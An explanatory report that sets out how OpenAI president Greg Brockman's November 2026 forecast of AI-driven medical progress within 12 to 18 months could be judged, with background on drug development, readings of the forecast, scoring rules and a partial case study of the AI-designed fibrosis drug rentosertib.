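# Judging Greg Brockman's forecast of AI medical breakthroughs within 12 to 18 months

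## What Brockman said, and how a discovery becomes a treatment

In November 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) would bring real progress in biology, health and the curing of diseases within the next 12 to 18 months. OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT and the GPT models it runs on. People had talked about AI cures before, as Brockman admitted, but he set a deadline. Counted from the day he spoke, the 12 months end in early November 2027 and the 18 months in early May 2028. That period is the forecast window.

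What could arrive by then depends heavily on which kinds of advance count. A new medicine usually takes 10 to 15 years to get from first idea to patients. Other advances take less time, such as a medicine already in its last trials, a new use for an old drug, or a correct diagnosis for someone whom several doctors have failed to diagnose.

### The session in Napa

Brockman spoke on Wednesday 4 November 2026 at WSJ Tech, the Wall Street Journal's technology conference in Napa, California. *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) gives the place and weekday, and *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (吕, 2026), a short item in the Chinese business daily Yicai, gives the date. Most of the news from his appearance was about money. Brockman said that the first half of the year had been hard, that business customers now brought in more than half of OpenAI's revenue, and that the company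 would be ready to list its shares in 2027. Kitson reports nothing about medicine.

The medical remarks circulated through a post on X by an account called Fireside Alpha, which quoted three passages from the session on 5 November. Neto (2026) reproduced them in *E se a morte passasse a ser uma escolha?* for the Portuguese technology site Pplware. In the first passage, Brockman talks about biology and suffering, raises "the question of even just thinking about death becoming a choice", and adds that "all of this is possible".

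Diseases come next. Cures, he granted, have become "a trope in this field", but he told the audience to expect "real delivery and real significant strides and impacts". He listed the areas as "biology, health, and curing of diseases", and the period as "the next 12 months, 18 months". (The tidier "12 to 18 months" is a paraphrase. He gave one figure and then the other.)

In the third passage he was a little more cautious, saying "I think it's gonna take time to really deliver on the full impacts", which he attributed to the nature of the field. He was confident because, he said, OpenAI has "models that are solving these unsolved problems" and now needs to apply them to the life sciences.

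Brockman made two claims, and only the first has a date. He expects strides in biology, health and curing diseases within the window. He also said that choosing death is possible, but he gave no year, so nothing that happens by May 2028 could prove him wrong on that. The caveat about "full impacts" may refer to the remark about death, or it may mean that the curing of diseases will itself have only begun by 2028. The dated claim is loose enough to have a weak, a middle and a strong reading, because Brockman named no disease or medicine, gave no number of patients, and spoke of impacts on curing rather than of a cure.

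### Who was speaking

Brockman's background is in software. He left college in 2010 to join the payments company Stripe, became its chief technology officer, and left in 2015 to co-found OpenAI, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He was also OpenAI's chief technology officer before he became its president. His authority grew in 2026. He recently began overseeing product development, as Kitson notes, and in August he called the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, to tell her that her time at the company was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*.

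He therefore has a lot of influence over what OpenAI builds and sells, and probably knows about models that the public has not seen. He also has a commercial interest in promoting the company, which at the time of the session was working on a funding round of around $30 billion that could value it at more than $1.4 trillion. A month later Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, reported on a memo in which Brockman made "time-discounted revenue" the company's guiding measure. The name suggests that revenue counts for less the later it arrives, and drug development takes a long time to produce any. This is a reason to look for evidence beyond his confidence, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

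Brockman's interest in medicine is partly personal. He said in an earlier interview that his wife had gone from specialist to specialist for five years before doctors diagnosed a genetic disease that affects her whole body. He blamed the way medicine splits knowledge between specialties, and argued that AI could connect what separate specialists miss. 张 summarised the interview for a Chinese financial news site in *OpenAI总裁Greg Brockman：AI已能生成新知识，智能体采用曲线“垂直上升*.

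### How the press took it

The technology press was mostly doubtful. In TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026), Rob Thubron pointed out that people have been promising huge breakthroughs within 12 to 18 months ever since ChatGPT came out, and that a president of OpenAI will always praise AI. He wrote that curing cancer and making death optional "still feels like the stuff of fantasy". He also recalled a claim by Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data company Palantir, that many AI researchers are so sure a cancer cure is coming that they have taken up smoking.

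In Poland, Albert Żurek made a similar complaint in Spider's Web's *Prezes ChatGPT mówi o długowieczności. "Śmierć stanie się wyborem* (2026). He conceded that doctors use AI as an aid and that researchers have specialist models, but said the average person has yet to notice a revolution in medicine after almost four years of such talk. He was content to wait 12 to 18 months and see. Another Polish article, Telepolis' *Już za momencik będziemy nieśmiertelni, czyli prezes OpenAI odleciał*, turned the forecast into a cure for all diseases in about 18 months, which Brockman did not promise. The Colombian magazine Semana's *Brockman, presidente de OpenAI, sorprendió con declaración inesperada sobre la IA* (2026) put the forecast under a heading that means "a promise with a deadline" and the remark about death under a separate heading.

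### From target to patient

Most medicines begin with a target, usually a protein whose activity drives a disease. Chronic myeloid leukaemia, a cancer of the white blood cells, is a good example because every step is well known. In 1960 two researchers in Philadelphia noticed an abnormally small chromosome in patients' cancer cells. Over the next three decades other scientists found that two chromosomes had swapped pieces, fusing two genes, and that the resulting protein, BCR-ABL, makes the cells multiply without restraint. BCR-ABL was the target, and few targets are so clearly the cause of a disease. A protein may be plentiful in sick people without causing their sickness, in which case a drug that blocks it won't help them, even if it works well in a test tube.

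Once they have a target, chemists look for a molecule that acts on it. They typically test thousands of compounds, keep the few that show some effect, and alter those repeatedly. The molecule has to act strongly on the target without affecting other proteins, survive in the body long enough to reach the diseased tissue, and be possible to manufacture. If the medicine will be a protein, such as an antibody, the search often starts with a binder, a protein that attaches to the target. The molecule that a company picks for development is called a drug candidate. For the leukaemia, the candidate was imatinib, which chemists at the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy, now part of Novartis, found in the early 1990s.

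Researchers next test the candidate on cells and then on animals, commonly one rodent species and one other, to learn how the body absorbs and breaks it down, which organs it damages and what dose might be safe for a person. Animal results are a poor guide to whether a medicine will work in people, and many candidates that cured mice have failed in patients. Before starting human trials in the United States, a company sends its results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that decides whether a medicine may be sold there. The FDA then has 30 days to block the trial.

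Trials in people normally have three phases:

- Phase 1 tests safety. Some 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, take the candidate in rising doses while doctors watch for harm. In cancer the volunteers are usually patients. This takes several months to a year or so.
- Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in patients with the disease, perhaps a hundred or a few hundred of them, and helps the company settle on a dose. It often takes about two years.
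- Phase 3 is meant to supply proof. Several hundred to several thousand patients take part, and chance decides who gets the new medicine and who gets a placebo or the standard treatment. It takes one to four years, sometimes longer.

Each trial has an endpoint, an outcome that the researchers choose in advance and measure at the end. It may be how long patients live, how they feel, or a surrogate endpoint such as a blood value or the size of a tumour on a scan. A surrogate can be measured sooner, but a change in it is less certain to matter to the patient. Much of the time in these trials is spent waiting. A trial that measures survival over two years needs two years after the last patient joins, and finding the patients can take another two. Roughly nine in ten candidates that enter Phase 1 never reach approval, most often because they do not work well enough.

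If Phase 3 succeeds, the company sends the FDA its full data, and the agency's reviewers check the trial results, the factory and the wording of the label. This usually takes about six months to a year. After approval, doctors still have to learn about the medicine and insurers have to agree to pay for it. Some side effects are so rare that they show up only once many thousands of people have taken it.

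Discovery and laboratory work take perhaps three to six years, the three trial phases take six or seven, and the review takes about one more, which is where the usual figure of 10 to 15 years comes from.

Some medicines have reached patients much faster than usual. The first patients took imatinib in June 1998, and the FDA approved it in May 2001. The early results were so strong that the agency accepted Phase 2 trials with surrogate endpoints while Phase 3 was still running. Even so, approval came nearly three years after the first patient took the drug, about twice the forecast's 18-month limit. The Covid-19 vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech was faster still. The first volunteers received it in April 2020, and the FDA authorised it for emergency use that December. But the companies overlapped the trial phases, tens of thousands of people volunteered, and the virus was spreading so widely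 that the difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people showed within months. Researchers had also worked on the underlying technology for years. Few of these advantages are available when testing treatments for rare or slow-moving diseases.

OpenAI's leaders do not dispute this sequence. Two weeks before the Napa session, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hoped AI would identify a candidate treatment for a major disease within the next couple of years. He described that as an early step, with testing and an FDA review still to come, according to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Hopes AI Will Produce Disease Treatment Candidate Within Years* (2026). On Altman's schedule, even the candidate might not appear until after Brockman's window closes.

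On the podcast No Priors, Brockman described a shorter route to treatment than developing a new drug. He argued that some diseases already have a treatment, but patients and doctors do not find it in time because the research is scattered over so many papers. He thought an AI system that recognised a patient's condition and found the matching research could bring existing treatments to more patients, and that this could have a practical effect soon. *布罗克曼称AI可帮患者匹配医学研究，但新药上市仍须临床试验* (2026), 凤凰网's account of the podcast, adds that new drugs, in his view, still have to go through safety checks and clinical trials.

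A related shortcut is repurposing, the use of an existing medicine for a disease it was not approved to treat. This saves years of work because chemists have already made the molecule and earlier trials have shown much about its safety. Doctors in the United States may prescribe it for the new disease without waiting for the FDA to approve that use. Researchers still have to show that it helps, which requires testing it in patients with a fair comparison.

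### General models and specialised biology models

Reports about medicine use "AI" to mean two quite different kinds of system. One is a general model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6, which learns from an enormous mixture of text, computer code and images. People use the same model to draft a contract, fix a program or discuss a blood test. In drug research, it works mainly with what scientists have written. A biologist can use it to search the literature, suggest which protein might be worth targeting, plan an experiment or write the code that analyses the results.

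A specialised biology model does one kind of biological task. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which was trained on protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. A user enters a protein's amino acid sequence, and AlphaFold predicts the shape the protein folds into. Other models do roughly the reverse: the user specifies a target, and the model proposes the sequence of a new protein to bind to it. A specialised model cannot explain a diagnosis or summarise a trial, but it will often do its own task far better than a general model working alone.

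The line between general and specialised models is not sharp. Researchers increasingly let a general model operate specialised ones by picking a target, sending a request to a protein-design program and sorting the resulting designs. Companies also adapt general models to a field. OpenAI has GPT-Rosalind, which Żurek describes as a specialist model for life-science researchers, a much broader purpose than predicting a protein's shape. When several systems contribute to a medicine, it can be hard to tell how much credit belongs to each and how much to the scientists.

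Brockman's own argument is based on what general models have done in mathematics. In the interview that 张 summarised, he said that OpenAI's models had found a counterexample for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and had so settled one of the seven Millennium Problems, a famous list of open questions in mathematics. He said that help of that quality puts conquering diseases and developing new drugs increasingly within reach.

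The inference is reasonable for finding ideas. If a model can find a proof that mathematicians had missed for generations, it may well find a drug target or a molecule that biologists have missed. But testing a medicine takes longer than checking a proof. A computer can verify a formal proof, sometimes within minutes, and the problem is then solved. A proposed medicine has to be tested in cells, then animals, then people, and researchers have to wait for results at each stage.

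## Turning the forecast into questions with clear answers

Someone has to write down before May 2028 which events would make Brockman's forecast true, or people will interpret it afterwards to suit themselves. An admirer of OpenAI could call it true because of an impressive laboratory result, while a critic could call it false because people still die of cancer. The forecast is vague enough that both might be sincere.

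### What the words allow

Brockman began the forecast with "I think that you're gonna see". He gave no probability, so a listener can only assume he thought the breakthroughs were more likely than not. He also predicted something the public would see, so a secret result inside OpenAI would not count.

Brockman said people would first see "real delivery". At a software company, delivering usually means shipping a product. By that standard a new health feature in ChatGPT would count, and OpenAI could release one whenever it liked. In medicine, the word suggests that a patient has received something that works. The start of the sentence helps a little, because Brockman conceded there that cures are a trope in his field before continuing with "but". He was contrasting delivery with talk, so he must have meant more than another announcement.

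"Significant strides" is weaker, since people can make strides towards a goal without reaching it. "Significant" is also ambiguous in medical news. It ordinarily means large or important, but statisticians call a difference significant when chance alone would rarely produce one that big. In a trial with a hundred thousand volunteers, a medicine's effect might be statistically significant even if it shortened a cold by only two hours.

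Brockman forecasts "impacts" on "biology, health, and curing of diseases". An impact on biology could be a discovery about cells that never leads to a medicine, and an impact on health could be a quicker diagnosis. Curing is the most ambitious of the three, but AI could affect it before anyone got better, for example by halving the time chemists need to find a drug candidate. It is also unclear whether the "and" requires progress in all three areas, because people list things loosely when they speak and he may have meant medicine in general.

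"Over the next 12 months, 18 months" could be a range, or Brockman could have said 12 and then revised it to 18. "Over" suggests that he expected results to keep arriving during the period, not only at the end.

### How the headlines changed it

The word "breakthroughs" comes from TechSpot's headline, which has Brockman predicting "major medical breakthroughs within 18 months", and does not appear in his own sentence. Spider's Web likewise told its Polish readers that he expected breakthrough discoveries in medicine within a year and a half. This wording makes the forecast harder to meet, because a field can make good progress for years without a breakthrough, meaning an event that people can name and date.

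Telepolis went much further, reporting a cure for all diseases in about 18 months. It changed "impacts on" curing diseases to a cure for all of them and left out the shorter of the two periods. It did keep the remark about death separate, writing that eternal life would come with time. This version is bound to fail, because one incurable patient in May 2028 would refute it, but its failure would not show that Brockman was wrong.

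It also clashes with what the heads of the leading AI companies said that year. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reports that in September Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to 10 years, which means between 2031 and 2036. Altman's date was 2035, judging by the title of a May interview, CNN's *OpenAI's Sam Altman trusts AI will treat most diseases by 2035* (2026). That title uses "treat" rather than "cure", although an editor may have chosen the word. Both men are among the most optimistic people in the industry, yet they spoke of most diseases, not all, and gave AI at least three years more than Telepolis did.

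### The clairvoyance test

Forecasters test whether a question is clear by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every future fact, including the contents of every scientific paper and the health of every patient, but who cannot read minds and has no opinions. If she would have to ask what somebody meant by a word before she could answer, the forecasters rewrite the question. Ronald Howard, a decision analyst at Stanford University, taught this idea as the "clarity test". Forecasting tournaments rely on it because the organisers cannot score a question if the players disagree about what the answer turned out to be.

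Suppose someone asks her whether AI will make significant strides in curing diseases by May 2028. Even if she knew that in March 2027 a molecule from an AI system would shrink the tumours of 11 out of 30 patients, she could not answer. She would first have to ask whether shrinking a tumour is a stride towards a cure, whether 11 patients are enough, and whether AI deserves the credit if chemists altered the molecule afterwards.

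Vague wording can make a forecast hard to judge. In 2007 Steve Ballmer, who then ran Microsoft, said there was no chance that the iPhone would get any significant market share. *Superforecasting*, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, shows that this forecast is surprisingly hard to prove wrong, although people often cite it as one of the great blunders in business. Ballmer did not explain which market he meant or what share he would call significant. Six years later Apple had roughly 40 per cent of the American smartphone market, but only about 6 per cent of worldwide mobile phone sales.

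A more precise question is whether the FDA will approve, by 4 May 2028, a medicine whose molecule an AI system designed. The clairvoyant would ask only about "designed", and the author could answer by pointing to a document, such as a paper in which the developers describe where the molecule came from. But it takes several questions to cover what Brockman said, because this one leaves out better diagnosis and new uses for old medicines. He could be right about those and still be judged wrong on this question.

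A question can involve some judgement and still pass the clairvoyant test. For example, we can ask how three named people would vote on whether a discovery is important. The clairvoyant knows how they would vote, even though she has no view on the discovery's importance.

### Choosing what to count

The deadline should be 4 May 2028, the end of Brockman's 12-to-18-month range. Using the later date can only help him, since anything that happens within 12 months also happens within 18. It is also worth checking progress on 4 November 2027, the 12-month mark, because if no breakthrough has appeared by then, he was at least wrong about the pace.

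Deciding whose AI should count is harder. Brockman named no company in the sentence that gave the timeframe, but he based his confidence on OpenAI's models. He had done the same on Sarah Guo and Elad Gil's podcast, No Priors. According to the episode description on CEOInterviews.AI's profile *Greg Brockman*, he discussed how OpenAI's agents had solved nearly 400 century-old mathematics problems and the technology's potential to transform other fields. On this evidence, he was forecasting his own company's success.

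The rules below accept any developer's AI, because Brockman told people what they would see, and a patient who recovers has no reason to care which company's software was involved. There is still a good reason to consider OpenAI separately. A small drug company may have designed a molecule with a specialised biology model in 2020 and may publish its decisive trial in 2027. The forecast could then come true through work that OpenAI had no part in and that began before ChatGPT existed. The judges should therefore record which system did the work, and answer each question a second time for OpenAI alone.

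They also need to decide whether an announcement is enough. *Man Announces That He Has Synthesized a New Schizophrenia Treatment* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a man who claimed to have made a treatment for schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease in his garage, using only ChatGPT. If announcements counted, a similar claim in 2027 would make the forecast true. Companies usually have more evidence, but they may overstate it to sell shares.

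Requiring publication in a peer-reviewed journal would be too strict, because journals often take six months or more to publish a paper. A result from the last third of Brockman's window might therefore appear too late to count. A fair compromise is to require a public document that gives the methods and the numbers, whether or not a journal has accepted it. OpenAI should find this easy to accept. EconoTimes reported that in his October interview with Matthew Berman, Altman argued that some basic scientific findings should be public even when they could have commercial value.

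Finally, curing one disease is enough, although the plural in "curing of diseases" could mean that one is too few. People say "the writing of books" about an author who has written only one, and a first cure for a disease such as Alzheimer's would satisfy almost everybody.

### Rules for the three readings

Some rules apply to all three readings. A result counts if it first becomes public between 4 November 2026 and 4 May 2028, even if the work began years earlier. The judges can use documents that appear in the three months after the deadline to establish what AI did, but not to add new results. "AI" covers both general models and specialised biology models. The system must have supplied at least one substantive part of the result, such as the target, the molecule, the main idea of an experiment, a diagnosis, or the match between a patient and a treatment. Drafting the paper or filling in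 the FDA's forms does not count. A result that satisfies a harder reading also satisfies the easier ones.

The weak reading becomes this question:

> Will researchers publish a result in biology or drug research that AI contributed to substantially, that laboratory experiments support, and that specialists consider important?

The deciding sources are the paper itself and a panel of three specialists with no financial ties to AI companies. The organisers name the specialists in advance. The panel decides by majority whether the result is among the year's most important in its speciality, regardless of how the researchers found it. A computer prediction that nobody has tested in a laboratory does not qualify.

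The panel is necessary because a looser version of the weak reading had already come true before Brockman spoke. Two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and molecules designed with AI were in human trials by the early 2020s. So entering Phase 1 is not enough for a drug candidate to qualify.

Anthropic's model Claude recently found a molecular machine that may be a new mechanism for editing genes, according to Mion. That news came out six weeks before the window opened, so it is too early to count. If a laboratory showed in 2027 that the mechanism can edit genes in human cells, the panel could consider that as a new result.

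For the middle reading, the question is about patients:

> Will a study with a fair comparison show that something AI contributed helped patients by an amount that matters to them?

A fair comparison is between patients whose care included the AI contribution and similar patients whose care did not, ideally assigned at random. The judges first check a public register such as ClinicalTrials.gov, where the researchers must have named their endpoint before they knew the results, and then read the paper or company statement that reports the outcome. If a company says only that its trial "met its endpoint", the result cannot count until the company publishes the figures.

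The contribution can be something other than a new medicine. Matching patients with existing treatments counts, for example, because Brockman expected this approach to work soon, according to 凤凰网.

The words "by an amount that matters" guard against trivial results. Brockman has said that 300 million people ask ChatGPT about their health each week, as 张 reported. With that many users, OpenAI could detect a difference too small for any of them to notice. The improvement must therefore be at least as large as the one the researchers called worthwhile when they planned the study. Several other borderline cases need a rule:

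- A surrogate endpoint counts only if the FDA already accepts it as grounds for approving medicines for that disease.
- High scores on medical exams, shorter paperwork and satisfied users do not count.
- A correct diagnosis counts only if the patients were better off afterwards.
- Another trial of a tool whose benefit is already established does not count. A Swedish trial of about 100,000 women had shown before 2026 that radiologists find more breast cancers with AI's help, so a repeat in another country would add nothing.
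- One patient's story does not count. If AI had ended the five-year search for Brockman's wife's diagnosis in an afternoon, it would have spared her a great deal. To show that it does this reliably, researchers would have to compare a few hundred undiagnosed patients whose doctors used it with a few hundred whose doctors did not.

The strong reading asks for a cure:

> Will doctors show in patients that a treatment cures a disease that had no cure on 4 November 2026, and that AI supplied the treatment's target, its molecule or the idea of using it?

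Here a cure means that patients have no sign of the disease and need no further treatment for it. Imatinib would not have counted when the FDA approved it, because patients had to keep taking it. Specialists differ over how long a patient must stay well. Doctors consider hepatitis C cured if they find no virus 12 weeks after the last dose. Cancer doctors often wait five years, and under that standard a medicine that patients first took during the forecast window could not qualify in time. To give such medicines a chance to qualify, the rule uses each speciality's own standard where that is a year or less, and otherwise requires only one year without the disease after treatment ends.

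At least half of all patients in the study, counting those who dropped out, must meet this standard. The study needs at least 20 patients, or ten if the disease is very rare. The treatment does not need FDA approval, because it can cure patients before the agency approves it. The disease must have been listed in the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases, or in Orphanet, a European database of rare diseases, on the day Brockman spoke. Otherwise a company could define a new subtype around the few patients who responded. A disease does not qualify if an existing treatment cures some patients, as bone marrow transplants do in sickle cell disease.

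Applied to some possible events, only the first of which resembles something that has already happened, the rules give these answers:

| Event during the window | Weak | Middle | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man announces a schizophrenia treatment that ChatGPT devised, without data | No | No | No |
| A laboratory shows that Claude's molecular machine edits genes in human cells | Yes, if the panel agrees | No | No |
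| OpenAI publishes a drug candidate for Alzheimer's disease that works in mice | Yes, if the panel agrees | No | No |
| In a randomised trial, patients live months longer when their doctors use AI to find existing treatments | Yes | Yes | No |
| A medicine whose molecule AI designed slows a fatal lung disease in Phase 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| A medicine whose molecule AI designed clears an incurable infection in 30 of 40 patients, who stay clear for a year without it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

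### Which reading to use

The strong reading, that Brockman expects a new cure to be proved in patients within 18 months, is unfair to him. He included a caveat about the full impacts and accepts that new drugs still need trials.

A better case for the weak reading comes from Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He hoped only for a candidate treatment within a couple of years, even though he thought the path after discovery could improve without giving up the protection that safety tests provide. Brockman, the company's president, may therefore have been thinking mainly of laboratory results.

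But Altman was talking about a new treatment, and Brockman's short route does not require one. An AI system that helps a doctor find an existing therapy could benefit patients well before May 2028, even if Altman's candidate never appears. If existing treatments count, the middle reading is probably the fairest to Brockman, because it fits both this route and the contrast between delivery and talk. Someone who puts more weight on the word "biology" could reasonably prefer the weak reading.

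The public has slightly different needs. A woman with motor neurone disease who reads about medical breakthroughs within 18 months wants to know whether she will get a treatment. She wouldn't learn that from a yes on the weak reading. She would learn something true from a no on the strong reading, but anyone who knows how long trials take could have predicted that answer in 2026. The middle reading is about patients like her, and its answer is harder to predict.

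In 2028 the judges should publish all three answers together. Otherwise, people could more easily cite a yes to the weak question as proof that AI had cured something, or a no to the strong question as proof that it had achieved nothing. If a newspaper has room for only one answer, it should print the answer to the middle question.

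## Grading a medical result and AI's share in it

To answer the three questions, the judges will have to decide how strong the evidence for a medical result is and how much of the credit belongs to AI. A molecule that software designed from scratch may not have helped anybody yet, and AI may have contributed only a suggestion to a medicine that has saved thousands of lives. The judges can therefore grade the two separately, with numbers from 1 to 9 for the evidence and letters from D up to A for AI's share.

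### How strong the evidence is

| Step | What a good result shows | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computer score | A program predicts that a protein drives a disease, or that a molecule will fit it | Whether the prediction is right |
| 2. Binding | The real molecule attaches to the real target in a test tube | Whether it gets into cells and changes them |
| 3. Cells | Living cells behave differently | How a whole body absorbs the molecule, and what else it damages |
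| 4. Animals | Something like the disease improves in a living body | Whether the human disease works the same way |
| 5. Phase 1 | People tolerate it for a short time | Whether it helps anyone |
| 6. Phase 2 | Some patients seem to improve | Whether the improvement is real, large enough and lasting |
| 7. Phase 3 | Patients do better than similar patients without it | Rare harms, and results in people whom the trial excluded |
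| 8. Approval | Regulators have checked the data and think the benefits outweigh the risks | Whether doctors prescribe it and patients keep taking it |
| 9. Ordinary care | Patients in everyday hospitals and clinics do better too | Effects over decades |

A treatment gets the number of the highest step it has completed with a good result. Starting a step does not count. Companies announce the first patient in a Phase 3 trial as a milestone, which it is for them, but enrolling that patient adds no evidence that the medicine works.

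Step 1 has become easy. A program can score millions of molecules in the time a chemist needs to make one, so a high score is weak evidence until somebody has made and tested the molecule. Step 6 is much harder. Only about a third of drugs get through Phase 2, according to the FDA figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, partly because Phase 2 is the first time the theory about the target is properly tested in people who have the disease.

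A repurposed medicine usually starts at step 5. Approval adds an independent check but no new patients. FDA reviewers reanalyse the data on individual patients, which a journal's referees rarely see. Evidence from ordinary care can mislead because doctors may give a new medicine mainly to patients who are fitter or sicker than the rest. The best evidence at step 9 therefore comes from trials that randomly assign treatments in ordinary hospitals.

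The number measures the treatment and is only weak evidence about the software that suggested it. One success shows that a method can work, but the judges would need to know how many of its other suggestions failed before calling it reliable.

### Surrogate endpoints and small trials

A trial can succeed without showing much about whether patients benefit if its endpoint is a poor surrogate. In the 1980s doctors often gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because people with such heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs did suppress them, but when a large American trial compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo, about two and a half times as many patients died on the drugs. The researchers stopped that part of the trial in 1989.

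A surrogate is trustworthy if several treatments that improved it also improved something patients care about. Blood pressure meets this standard because many different drugs lower it and prevent strokes. For lung scarring, the usual surrogate is forced vital capacity (FVC), the volume of air a person can blow out after the deepest possible breath. Patients whose FVC falls quickly tend to die sooner, and regulators accept a one-year change in FVC as grounds for approval. A three-month change is less informative because the disease progresses slowly and the reading depends on how hard the patient blows that day.

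Small trials have a different weakness, because chance can make a useless medicine look effective. If three-month changes in FVC vary between patients with a standard deviation of 175 millilitres, the average for a group of n patients has a standard error of 175/√n, which is about 41 millilitres for 18 patients and about 14 for 160. Averages are often off by one standard error and occasionally by two, so in a group of 18, a useless medicine could appear to add 80 millilitres to patients' lung capacity.

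Companies also take forward the drug candidates and doses with the best early results, and some of those results are partly due to luck. Larger trials therefore tend to show weaker results. Promising small trials are common in lung fibrosis, whether or not AI was involved. MIMS's *Hedgehog pathway inhibitor looks good for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025) describes a 41-patient trial in which the drug taladegib appeared to help after 12 weeks.

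Even large trials can have puzzling results. In October 2026 Bristol Myers Squibb announced the results of a Phase 3 trial of another lung medicine, admilparant, in about 1,255 people. The lower dose significantly slowed the loss of lung capacity but the higher dose did not, although one would expect it to work at least as well. Johnson (2026) pointed out in *ALOFT-IPF* that the company did not say how large either effect was. If AI had designed admilparant, the judges would have to wait for those figures.

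### What counts as a cure

Under the rule for the strong reading, a cured patient has no sign of the disease and needs no further treatment for it. For cancer, researchers can also check statistically whether the disease is likely to come back. They follow a large group of treated patients for years, and if the survivors' death rate falls to that of other people of the same age, the survivors as a group are probably cured.

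Remission means that the signs of a disease have gone or greatly diminished, though this may be temporary or depend on the patient still taking a medicine. A disease under control is still present but does less harm. Modern HIV pills, for example, reduce the virus to a level that ordinary tests can't detect. People who take them can expect to live almost as long as anyone else, but the virus usually returns within weeks if they stop. Slowing a disease is a weaker form of control.

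Prevention is a separate case because the person never becomes ill. It can do more good than any cure, as the smallpox vaccine did, but a new vaccine would not answer the strong question. It could answer the middle question if fewer people fell ill in a fair comparison.

The judges can assess most claims of a cure by asking whether the disease returns when the patient stops taking the medicine. If it does, the medicine was controlling the disease, not curing it. A cure doesn't have to repair existing damage, so someone cured of hepatitis C can still have a badly scarred liver.

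### How much credit AI deserves

Charlotte Deane, a professor at the University of Oxford, said in Human Progress' *How AI Uncovers New Ways to Tackle Difficult Diseases* that there is no agreed definition of an "AI-discovered" drug, and that people had been heavily involved in every example so far. In *Beyond Language*, Sherman (2026), chief innovation officer of the drug company PsiThera, objects that people speak of AI in drug discovery as if it were one thing. He argues that language models which organise information and automate tasks leave much of the work of finding a medicine undone.

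Four grades cover most cases:

- A: AI supplied both the target and the molecule.
- B: AI supplied one thing that the result depends on, such as the target, the molecule, a diagnosis, or the idea of using an old medicine for a new disease.
- C: AI helped people choose or improve something they already had, for example by ranking the chemists' own designs.
- D: AI only saved work, by summarising papers, drafting trial documents or finding patients to enrol.

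An A or a B satisfies the rule that AI must have supplied a substantive part of the result. A C normally doesn't, and a D never does. Software that halved the time needed to recruit patients would get one of the lower grades because it wouldn't change the medicine itself. That may seem harsh, since trials take up more of the 10 to 15 years than discovery does, and such software might bring a medicine to market sooner than software that designed it.

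The letter records what AI did, but the judges also need to ask whether someone else would soon have done it anyway. Inventions often occur to several people at once. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876, so without Bell the telephone would have arrived only slightly later. In medicine, the judges can look for earlier papers that proposed the same idea and for rivals who were testing it without AI. They can also compare how long the project took with how long such work usually takes. They should publish a rough estimate, such as "a few months sooner" or "several years sooner", beside the letter.

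### Rentosertib: a new target and a new molecule

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) scars the lungs, for no known reason, until patients can't get enough oxygen. Half of them die within about two to four years of diagnosis. The three approved medicines slow the disease but don't cure it, according to *Pulmonary Fibroblast Heterogeneity and Functional Remodeling in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*. Rentosertib, an experimental IPF pill from Insilico Medicine, has perhaps the best claim of any medicine to the label "AI-designed".

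Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) describe how the company found it in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. They ran data from the tissue of IPF patients through PandaOmics, Insilico's target-finding program, which also draws on scientific papers, grant applications and trial records. Several algorithms scored the candidate genes. The scientists restricted the search to kinases, a family of enzymes that drugs can often block, and filtered the results for novel targets that a small molecule could reach. The top result was an enzyme called TNIK. Other researchers had linked it to processes that drive scarring, but it had not been studied as a target for treating IPF.

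A second program, Chemistry42, then generated molecules to fit TNIK. The scientists used existing crystal structures to choose which pocket of the enzyme to target, and specified contacts that a molecule should make there. The first molecules the chemists tested bound strongly but would have been poor medicines, because liver enzymes broke them down too fast and they barely dissolved. Further design work produced rentosertib, which binds strongly, occupying half of the available TNIK at a concentration of about 4 nanomolar (four billionths of a mole per litre). It reduced scarring in mice and rats, and was tolerable in a Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers.

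Xu Zuojun of Peking Union Medical College Hospital and his colleagues published the first results in patients in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. This was a Phase 2a trial, the smaller and earlier part of Phase 2. The researchers randomly assigned 71 people in China to one of four groups for 12 weeks: 30 milligrams once a day, 30 milligrams twice a day, 60 milligrams once a day, or a placebo. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* notes that patients could stay on their usual medicines. The primary endpoint was safety, measured by the share of patients who had any adverse event, which was 71 per cent on the placebo and between 72 and 83 per cent on the drug. The adverse events included liver damage and diarrhoea.

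The news reports focused on a secondary endpoint, lung capacity, measured as FVC. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients on 60 milligrams once a day, and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the 17 on placebo. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, roughly the ranges of true values that fit the data, were 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo. A rough calculation from those intervals puts the drug's advantage between zero and about 240 millilitres.

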